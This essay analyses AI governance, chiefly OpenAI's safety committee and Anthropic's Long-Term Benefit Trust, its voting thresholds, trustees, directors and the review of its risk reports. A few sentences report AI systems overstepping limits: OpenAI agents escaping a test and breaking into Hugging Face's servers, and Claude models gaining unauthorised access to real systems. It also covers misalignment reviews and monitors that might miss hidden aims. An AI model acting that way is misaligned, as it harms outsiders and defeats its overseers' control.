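- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it, which the department failed to do. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

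Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or the people concerned. The researchers gave specific and plausible explanations, but they chose what to include. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and write that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. If the company relied on that memo, they had no chance to respond to it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, but OpenAI rejects this.

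Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three, the dismissals could make it harder for the committee to learn what employees know. Its members depend on managers' briefings unless employees come to them, and Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Employees may decide that it is safer to stay quiet, even if they don't know who was right. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. The committee has good reason to insist on this, because such rules are part of the safety processes it oversees.

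David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, also resigned, and his departure became public in the same week. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Safety staff who remain may have more influence than these departures suggest. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on the pace of AI development. In 2023 the staff used their leverage to bring back the chief executive, and a large enough group could also use it to support a committee that wanted to slow a launch.

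### What outsiders can check

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. That has not happened so far. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. The arrangement has written rules on conversations with employees, disputes and publication, which may also answer part of the researchers' request for clarity.

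The committee has lacked a source of technical evidence other than the managers who want to launch, and embedded assessors could provide one. How much they help will depend on whether they can report bad results directly to Kolter and Christiano and whether OpenAI can delay or narrow what they publish.

When Christiano joined the committee, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and he wanted the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

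The committee does poorly by that standard. It has strong formal powers, a chair who knows the technology and, since September, a second member from outside the company's board. But there is no public record of it overruling Altman, and because its work is confidential, the public would not know if it had. Some months after each major release, the committee could publish whether it had asked for changes and whether managers had made them, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

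## Anthropic's design: from a long-term benefit committee to a trust that elects directors

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI, and TIME reported in 2024 that one of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. They kept the idea that investors should not control the board. But while OpenAI's nonprofit directors oversaw the business themselves, Anthropic planned a separate body that would choose directors and leave the oversight to them.

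### The committee of 2021

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. The documents for that round provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, whose members would have no connection to the company or its backers and would have the final say on matters including who sat on the board. Waters and Kruppa (2021) were probably the first to report the plan, in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, published by the Financial Times the same day. A few days later, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) named the backers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, but did not mention the committee.

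When Anthropic presented the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it explained in a footnote what had happened to the committee. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, so the company spent the time looking for weaknesses in the legal structure, fixing them and considering candidates. By this account, Anthropic replaced the committee before it had any directors to elect. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that the trust was meant to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the first one until May 2024.

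The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, whereas the committee was described as having the final say on other matters too. Anthropic may have reduced the planned powers during the redesign, or the early description of the committee may have been imprecise. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but its board chose the first five.

Anthropic's stated purpose also changed. In the 2021 version of its founding documents, the company promised advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The trust shares the company's purpose, so the later wording gives its trustees a clearer reason to think about distant risks than the first did.

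### The case for an elector with no stake

Anthropic's argument for such a body has four steps:

- AI can badly harm people who have no dealings with the company that makes it.
- Investors profit from an early release and bear little of that harm.
- Directors tend to serve the people who can elect, remove and sue them.
- Someone with no stake in the profits should therefore elect at least some of the directors.

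An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and Anthropic compared AI's externalities with pollution from factories and the risk that banks create for the financial system. A customer who dislikes a product's risks can demand better terms or go elsewhere, but the general public has no contract to renegotiate. This part of the argument is hard to dispute. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which was not running the test.

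Harm to outsiders, however, is usually an argument for regulation. Anthropic answered in 2023 that AI was advancing too fast for the law to keep up. Europe and California have since passed rules, though California's fines are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to have done a good job but that such structures were "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern AGI. He wanted governments to issue binding rules.

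One careful company can also do only so much. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that if only one or two AI companies have such guardians, their rivals will rush to take the opportunities they give up. If Anthropic withholds a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later, Anthropic has delayed the danger to the public by a month. The objection is weaker for harms that depend on Anthropic's own conduct, such as the theft of a model it failed to protect.

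Suppose, for example, that a developer worth $100 billion could release a model now or spend $2 billion to test it for three more months. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage to other people and wipes out the company. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, and releasing now leaves them $1 billion better off on average than waiting. Even if the victims received the company's entire $100 billion, the victims' expected loss would be $4 billion.

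Safety and profit are compatible in most decisions. A model that misbehaves loses customers, and Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together. Anthropic therefore expected the trust to concern itself only with extreme events, not ordinary commercial strategy. Its examples were making sure that managers have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by a foreign state, before trying to be first to market. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that extra testing time and an early launch were "at least theoretically in tension". The argument supports a trust that almost never intervenes, which would be difficult to tell from an ineffective one.

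Fried and Reiter expect the trustees' preferences to sway the directors the trust chooses. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a transcript of a talk at Stanford, an Anthropic speaker said that the company would hold back a future "Claude 7" if it was unsure the model was safe, and that doing so would be riskier for an ordinary company whose shareholders objected. Public benefit status gives directors the freedom to hold back a model, but only an elector who cares about safety has a reason to replace directors who don't use that freedom.

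Elections are only one influence on a board, however. No investor elected the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, yet they gave way to the staff and Microsoft. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust also owe duties to the shareholders, and TIME concluded that in practice they would face similar incentives to the rest of the board. Anthropic promises that the trustees are financially disinterested, but the directors they elect may own shares.

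The final step is the weakest. A trustee with no shares has no financial reason to rush a launch or to stop one. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals", because nobody can reward them for serving the public well. They may do too little, perhaps because they come to share the outlook of the managers they consult. They may also do too much. Fried and Reiter's main example is the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which they think harmed both the company's owner and the board's own cause. Anthropic relied on choosing the right people, and spent a year looking for candidates with good judgment and an understanding of AI's risks. That may well have worked for the first five trustees, but the structure also has to work with their successors.

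### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for particular people, such as a founder's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design and draft the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five voting trustees make the important decisions, while a Delaware trust company acts as an administrative trustee with narrow duties, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

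The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic strikes the balance required of any public benefit corporation. A trustee can therefore act on the view that a launch is too dangerous, or that the commercial loss from delaying it is too large. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has only one goal, which is that AGI should benefit humanity. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect could choose to put investors first every time.

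The company and certain groups of shareholders can ask a court to hold the trustees to the trust's terms. The shareholders must have held a large enough stake for long enough, but Anthropic has not published the percentage or the period. A minimum period would at least prevent a hostile investor from buying shares and suing immediately. The lawyers do not list the public, for whose benefit the trustees are supposed to act, among those who can enforce the trust.

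### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic created the Class T shares for the trust when it closed its Series C investment round in 2023. The shares let the trust elect and remove certain directors but give it no right to dividends or to a payout if the company shuts down. The company covers the trust's expenses, which Fried and Reiter understand to be modest. When it created the shares, Anthropic also added a board seat for the Series C and later investors.

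The trust's power grew in stages. Each stage began on a fixed date or once the company had raised a certain amount of money, whichever came first.

| The trust's seats | Latest date | Funding that could bring it forward | When the right took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | – | – | 2023 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | $5 billion | July 2024 |
| Three of five | May 2027 | $6 billion | November 2024 |

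A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause that set the start of the last stage, when the trust could elect a majority of the board. That stage began eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came first. Anthropic started slowly because, it argued, a young company works best with few people to consult, while its effects on society grow with age. A gradual start also gave it time to correct an untried design. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust gained the right to elect a majority two and a half years before the 2027 date. This fits the argument about externalities, since a company with more money can train more dangerous models. But the trust was much slower to use its right to elect directors.

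Anthropic's charter (its certificate of incorporation) also protects the trust's directors from being outvoted if the company adds board seats. Anthropic cannot change the size of the board without the trust's consent unless the trust elects at least half of any new directors. When the board grew from five seats to seven, the trust's seats increased from three to four, so it kept its majority.

Yet a majority did not give the trust's directors full control. Until September 2026, the certificate allowed for a list of decisions that needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred shareholders (investors who hold a separate class of stock) or at least 61% of the directors in office. Three directors out of five are 60% and four out of seven are 57%, so on those matters the trust's directors could block a proposal but needed at least one other director to pass it. The list is in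 an unpublished agreement with investors, so it is unclear whether it covered only matters such as share sales or also the chief executive's job.

The 61% rule was removed from the certificate in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The investors' agreement may still contain a similar rule. Under the amended certificate, the chief executive breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. His side would therefore win if one of the trust's four seats were empty and the other six directors split evenly. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in one on whether to release a model.

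### How trustees get and keep their places

Trustees serve for one year, and the trustees in office elect their successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a hospital's directors choose new directors. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The rule gives managers no veto, but they can make it awkward to appoint someone they dislike.

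The short term is meant to make trustees review each other often. But a trustee who annoys the others can also lose their seat within a year, without anyone having to find fault with their conduct. Three of the five trustees could gradually remove everyone who disagrees with them. Longer terms would better protect a lone dissenter, but would also keep a poor trustee in office longer.

The trustees can learn more than ordinary shareholders because Anthropic signed an agreement that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for instance, to protect confidential customer information or where the cost would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. A request for the results of a failed safety test should easily qualify, but the trustees, like directors, have to know that the test took place before they can ask for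 them.

### Can the trust block decisions?

The certificate also entitles the trust to five calendar days' notice of certain actions, including a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes and, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If notice arrives on a Thursday evening, the trustees have three working days, until Tuesday, to understand the deal, speak to their directors and, if necessary, replace one. That is very little time to judge an unfamiliar transaction, though it is enough to react to one they already expected.

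In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions, in a report published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, filed four days later, gives the trust no general power to do so. Apart from electing and removing its directors, the trust has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Fried and Reiter, who read an earlier version of the certificate, also found no veto over major transactions. A table in their paper lists a veto over changes to the company's public benefit, but their text contradicts it.

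The newspaper was right in a looser sense, because the trust can refuse changes that would weaken its right to elect directors, and the directors it elects can vote down a merger or a product launch if enough of them agree. But the trustees do not vote on the board, so to stop a deal that any of their directors favoured, they would have to replace those directors before it went through. The unpublished trust agreement might give the trust further powers, though Anthropic would have had little reason to leave them out when promoting the trust to the public.

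### Three ways to change the trust

Anthropic had to make the trust hard to undo when the stakes were high, but it also expected to have got some things wrong. The original rules provided three ways to make major changes to the trust or its powers:

- the trustees and the shareholders agree;
- the trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board;
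- a large enough supermajority of shareholders agrees, without the trustees' consent.

Letting the directors approve rule changes made sense while the trust was new. That option ended once the trust could elect most of the directors, because the trustees and the directors they had chosen could then have rewritten the rules between themselves. Anthropic calls the shareholders' power to act alone a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

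Anthropic did not announce how large the supermajority had to be. AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware in 2024 and published the figures. The threshold could be met either by separate approval from the founders, the Series A investors of 2021 and the other voting preferred shareholders, or by a combined count of all votes. Both requirements became harder to meet in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

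| Who has to approve | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group by group:** founders' voting common shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or all votes together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

These totals exclude the trust's own shares and all non-voting shares. Israel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google, which had invested some $6 billion between them, had no votes. The Series B shares, many of which first belonged to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also had no votes.

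### An invented list of shareholders

Suppose the founders hold 40 million votes, the Series A investors 15 million, the other preferred shareholders 35 million, and employees and others with common shares 10 million. The trust's directors have delayed a model for six months, and some shareholders propose to abolish the trust. The table shows the votes each group casts in favour, in millions.

| Who is in favour | Founders (40) | Series A (15) | Other preferred (35) | Other common (10) | Total | Until November 2025 | Afterwards |
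|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone but the founders | 0 | 15 | 35 | 10 | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| Most of every group | 24 | 9 | 28 | 8 | 69 | Passes | Fails |
| Nearly all founders, few employees | 32 | 9 | 28 | 2 | 71 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone but most of Series A | 40 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 90 | Passes | Passes |

The headline figure of 85% overstates how much agreement the shareholders needed. A proposal with 69% or 71% support falls short of the overall threshold in both periods, but it can still pass group by group. With 69%, it passes under the early rules because more than half of each group agrees, but fails under the later rules because only 60% of the founders' votes are in favour. With 71%, four-fifths of the founders' votes are in favour, and it passes under the later rules too.

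The founders' votes matter most in this example. If all seven have equal holdings, five can block a proposal on their own under the early rules, and three can under the later ones. The trust is safe from outside investors as long as a few founders support it. If it tried to restrain the founders, it would have to rely on the other shareholders.

In reality the founders' position was less secure. Fried and Reiter cite an estimate from February 2026 that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or about 13% in total. They needed more than 15% of the votes to block the 85% route. If a fifth of all shares carried no votes, but all the founders' shares carried votes, their 13% of the company would give them about 16% of the votes. New sales of voting shares could soon have pushed them below that threshold.

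These thresholds apply to the parts of the certificate that protect the trust, and changing those parts also requires the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the four the trust elects. If the trustees pick loyal directors, shareholders cannot remove the Class T shares' powers by amending the certificate, however many of them agree.

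The separate trust agreement may not have the same protection. Shareholders who could amend it might replace the trustees without changing the Class T shares, and the new trustees would then have a valid right to elect a majority of the board. According to Morley and colleagues, a single set of procedures governs amendments to the agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the trust and the company. That suggests the same shareholder thresholds apply to all of them, but it does not show that the board has to approve a change to the trust agreement.

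### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Lab Watch, raised this problem in 2024, before he had the certificate. His post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made two main objections, both based on what the company and its lawyers had published. A shareholder supermajority of unknown size could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and some shareholders could "enforce" it, though nobody had explained how. A few large investors might control enough votes to do either. They might never need to, because trustees who knew they could be overruled would avoid provoking shareholders.

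He also reasoned that publishing the percentages would take Anthropic almost no effort, so the most likely reason for withholding them was that they would look bad. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an outsider read it and report any serious concerns. He was not arguing for trustees to have unlimited power, and he accepted that someone might need to step in if they behaved badly.

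Several of Stein-Perlman's worries have since eased. Israel said that Amazon and Google, the most obvious suspects, had no votes. Someone independent told Stein-Perlman that the enforcement clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, though he had not verified this. That reading fits the lawyers' account, which treats enforcement and amendment as separate matters. The thresholds he found were not low. He thought the early ones were weak but later tentatively judged the whole arrangement reasonable. The guess that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing was mostly wrong, at least about the numbers.

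The point about deterrence has held up better, and Fried and Reiter largely agree with it. They expect fear of the kill switch to keep the trust's directors from pursuing the mission in ways that most shareholders strongly oppose. They see this as an advantage because it makes a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis less likely, though they accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They doubt that a supermajority of shareholders would use the kill switch while humanity was really in danger, partly because of the public criticism that would follow. That is reassuring only if shareholders can recognise the danger in time. The trust would matter most when the evidence alarmed specialists but didn't convince anyone else, and investors could then sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable.

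Anthropic has given different audiences different impressions of the trust's strength. During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, partly because of those directors' duties to shareholders. The company has presented the trust to the public as a way to put humanity's interests first in extreme events, which could require dismissing the chief executive. Israel's assurance was probably too strong, since a majority of the board can still do that. But trustees who heard his assurance might well conclude that the company did not expect them to seek the chief executive's dismissal.

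By October 2026 the certificate gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust. Loops found that converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. Any power to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had still not published. The certificate also refers to a voting agreement, also unpublished, that the trust appears to have signed. Loops thought this agreement might require the trust to choose its directors in a particular way.

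## Anthropic's trust at work, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, all five trustees were in place. One left three months later, and the trust had not returned to five members by October 2026. It was also slow to fill the board seats it controls. The directors it had appointed became a majority of the board in April 2026 but lost that majority five weeks later, when one resigned.

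### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Main role when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – | – |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
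| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 | Term ended |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 | Term ended |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | – | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court justice | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
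| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | 9 July 2026 | – | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | 21 October 2026 | – | – |

Anthropic explained the first two departures in notes to its 2023 announcement. Bahl and Robinson stayed much longer. Anthropic (2026) announced the end of their terms on the day Cuéllar joined, and these changes reduced the trust from four members to three.

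The trust had only three members for about 22 of its first 37 months. If it decides by simple majority, two people could have chosen most of the directors of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Investors apparently had not reduced the size of the trust, a possibility that Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, raised in an online discussion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs took one of two open seats, which left one to fill.

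Trustee succession, at least, has worked as planned. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. By October 2026 only Shah remained from that group, and serving trustees had elected the trust's other three members after consulting the company.

### A trustee who joined the company

Cuéllar's departure is the most awkward of the five. After about seven months as a trustee, he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He knew AI policy well, having co-led California's working group on advanced AI models.

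When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trustees as independent because they hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. That test does not cover jobs they might take afterwards. A trustee who owns no shares but hopes to work for Anthropic still has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Making trustees wait two years before taking a job at the company would remove the doubt, but it would also put off some candidates.

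The other ties between trustees and the company are weaker. Stubbs had advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped it get access to several companies' models, including Claude, as The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported. He therefore represented a customer and had no stake in Anthropic's profits. Bernanke will contribute to Anthropic's economic research.

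Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, wanted its members to be independent but also to have "a close working relationship" with the company. Trustees who often talk to managers hear about problems early and know whom to ask. But they may also find it harder to replace directors for being too soft on managers the trustees have been advising.

### Four directors, mostly late

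The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages as Anthropic raised money. Its appointments came well after each stage.

| Director | Background | Appointment announced | Right to the seat began | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the data software company Confluent | May 2024 | 2023 | About 8 months, counted from September 2023 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | July 2024 | 10 months |
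| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | 13 February 2026 | November 2024 | 15 months |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | When the board grew to seven seats | Not known |

The trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024, but its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026, 17 months later. For much of that time, it had chosen two of the five directors and could have chosen a third.

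Anthropic can partly answer this by pointing to its original calendar, which gave the trust a majority by May 2027 at the latest. Narasimhan joined more than a year before that deadline. But Anthropic had also tied the stages to fundraising, and it raised the money faster than expected. The trustees didn't speed up their search to match.

It is also unclear whether the trust chose Liddell. Anthropic named the trust when it announced the appointments of Hastings and Narasimhan, but not when it announced Liddell's. Because other people already held the shareholders' three seats, loops concluded that the trust must have chosen him. Kingston first thought the same, then decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting its president, Daniela Amodei, among the trust's four directors. If Kingston is right, one of the directors who were supposed to answer to the trust was a senior manager. The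 account by loops fits the board's structure better, since it gives the common shareholders two seats, for the two Amodeis.

The trust has explained its choices in general terms. According to Anthropic, Shah said the trust chose Hastings for "his impressive leadership experience, deep philanthropic work", and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Anthropic stressed that Narasimhan had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and their managers are used to trials that delay a launch. Liddell's experience was more useful for the coming share sale. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) credited him with a key role in taking General Motors public.

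### Three against three

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His resignation left Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the directors whom the trust is usually understood to have chosen. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elect.

A tied vote normally fails, so each group of three could block the other. But the certificate as amended in September 2026 gives the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, so his side can pass a motion with three votes while the trust's side needs four.

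If managers asked the board to approve a $20 billion contract for computing power and the trust's three directors wanted a safety review first, the tie-break would let the contract go ahead instead of having to wait. If the same three directors proposed holding back a new model and the others voted against them, the motion would fail with or without the tie-break. Managers can make most decisions without a board vote, so they are usually free to carry on after a motion fails. The trust's three directors also could not have dismissed Dario Amodei, even if a conflict of interest had kept him from breaking the tie, because three votes out of six are not a majority.

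The seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, four and a half months after Kreps left, when loops urged the trust to "get on filling that vacant seat". Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. Four of the seven authorised seats are a majority even if one of the four is empty, so this wording does not show that the trust has found a successor.

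The trust alone was to blame for how long the vacancy lasted, since the trustees could have elected someone at any time. They may have wanted to choose carefully before the company listed its shares. But two of the trust's own five seats were also empty from early August until Stubbs arrived. In those weeks, Anthropic amended its certificate and prepared to sell shares to the public while one of the four board seats the trust fills was still vacant.

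### Consulted, but without a veto

The trust also has a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety rules. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Before releasing a model, they must send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and any feedback from reviewers. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

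The trustees therefore learn of a release before it happens, which DeepMind's health panel and Axon's ethics board could not count on. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. A trustee alarmed by the report can advise managers to wait, speak to the directors or try to replace one, but the launch could easily happen before a director is replaced.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The trustees' advice on the change is not public.

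The late appointments may have mattered most here. When Anthropic made this change, the most important revision of its safety rules so far, the trust's directors held at most three of the six occupied board seats. If the third director had been in place a year earlier, on a board of five, the trust's directors would have been a majority when the change was made. They might well have voted for it anyway, and none of them is known to have objected.

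The trust's one regular chance to address outsiders is Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, and the 2026 report includes commentary from the trust. This commentary is useful because the trustees hold no shares in the company, but the company produces the report.

### How good are the reports?

The best public evidence of how far trustees can rely on Anthropic's safety reports comes from the Risk Reports that the company began publishing in 2026. These assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed parts of them.

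*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

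A trustee who read only the conclusion would have been right to accept it that summer, but the reason for accepting it weakens as models become more capable. The review was also limited because it was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found more basic mistakes. Anthropic's February report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

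The August report was more cautious. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Even honest managers could not have told the trust about the gap before someone at Anthropic discovered it, so trustees need some source of evidence besides the managers' papers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a review by the company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside check.

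METR later got much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers.

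That concern is reasonable, and it makes the trust more important because the public cannot check the redacted evidence. The trustees have a contractual right to request information and no competing product in which to use it. They could read the same evidence as METR and ask why METR disagreed with the company about the threshold.

### Who on the trust could tell?

Critics doubt that the current trustees have the expertise to do this. Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. The trust lost its only technical alignment researcher when Christiano left in April 2024. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety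 committee.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who also questioned the trust's legal powers, found it worrying that AI safety experts had left and not been replaced by similar people. Kingston thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

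Anthropic's reply is that AI will affect much more than technology. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it said it expected AI to reshape global health, international security and the working of democratic institutions, among other things, and that the trust's membership reflected this. Shah made a similar case for Cuéllar, arguing that the trust needed people who understood competition between states.

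The trustees' backgrounds are also more useful than the critics allow. Bernanke and Stubbs, for example, could both ask good questions about weak evidence. An economist like Bernanke would quickly see the problem with a small survey that counts a missing answer as a "no". Stubbs worked on measurements showing that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and has written about how to reproduce research done with AI models that give different answers to the same question. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

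But neither is likely to know from experience whether a monitoring system would catch a model that was hiding its aims, and this was the part of the August report that METR trusted least. The trustees can hire or consult specialists, but someone has to know what to ask them. The trust could easily answer this criticism by appointing an alignment researcher to its open fifth seat, which would still leave four seats for people from other fields.

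None of the directors the trust chose is known mainly for work on AI safety either. Between them, they have run a streaming service, a drug company, a software firm and the finances of large corporations, and all of them know how to question a chief executive.

### No public disagreement

The trust is not known to have disagreed with Anthropic in public, though it has had occasions to do so. One was the change to the safety policy. Another came on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company then told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

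The trust's public silence is weak evidence about whether it influenced Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell a trust that changed managers' minds in private from one that never tried, and trustees who criticised the company in the press might hear less from its staff. Anthropic also expected the trust to intervene only in extreme cases.

Departing trustees can speak more freely, and those who spoke were complimentary. Bahl praised "the seriousness with which Anthropic's leadership approaches questions of safety", and Robinson said the company's commitment had endured as it grew. Both statements appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, where criticism would have been surprising, but neither trustee had to praise the company so warmly.

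If the trust ever clashes with the company, its members' reputations may matter more than their formal powers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke "a rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question. Investors would notice if a former head of the Federal Reserve resigned in protest, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did.

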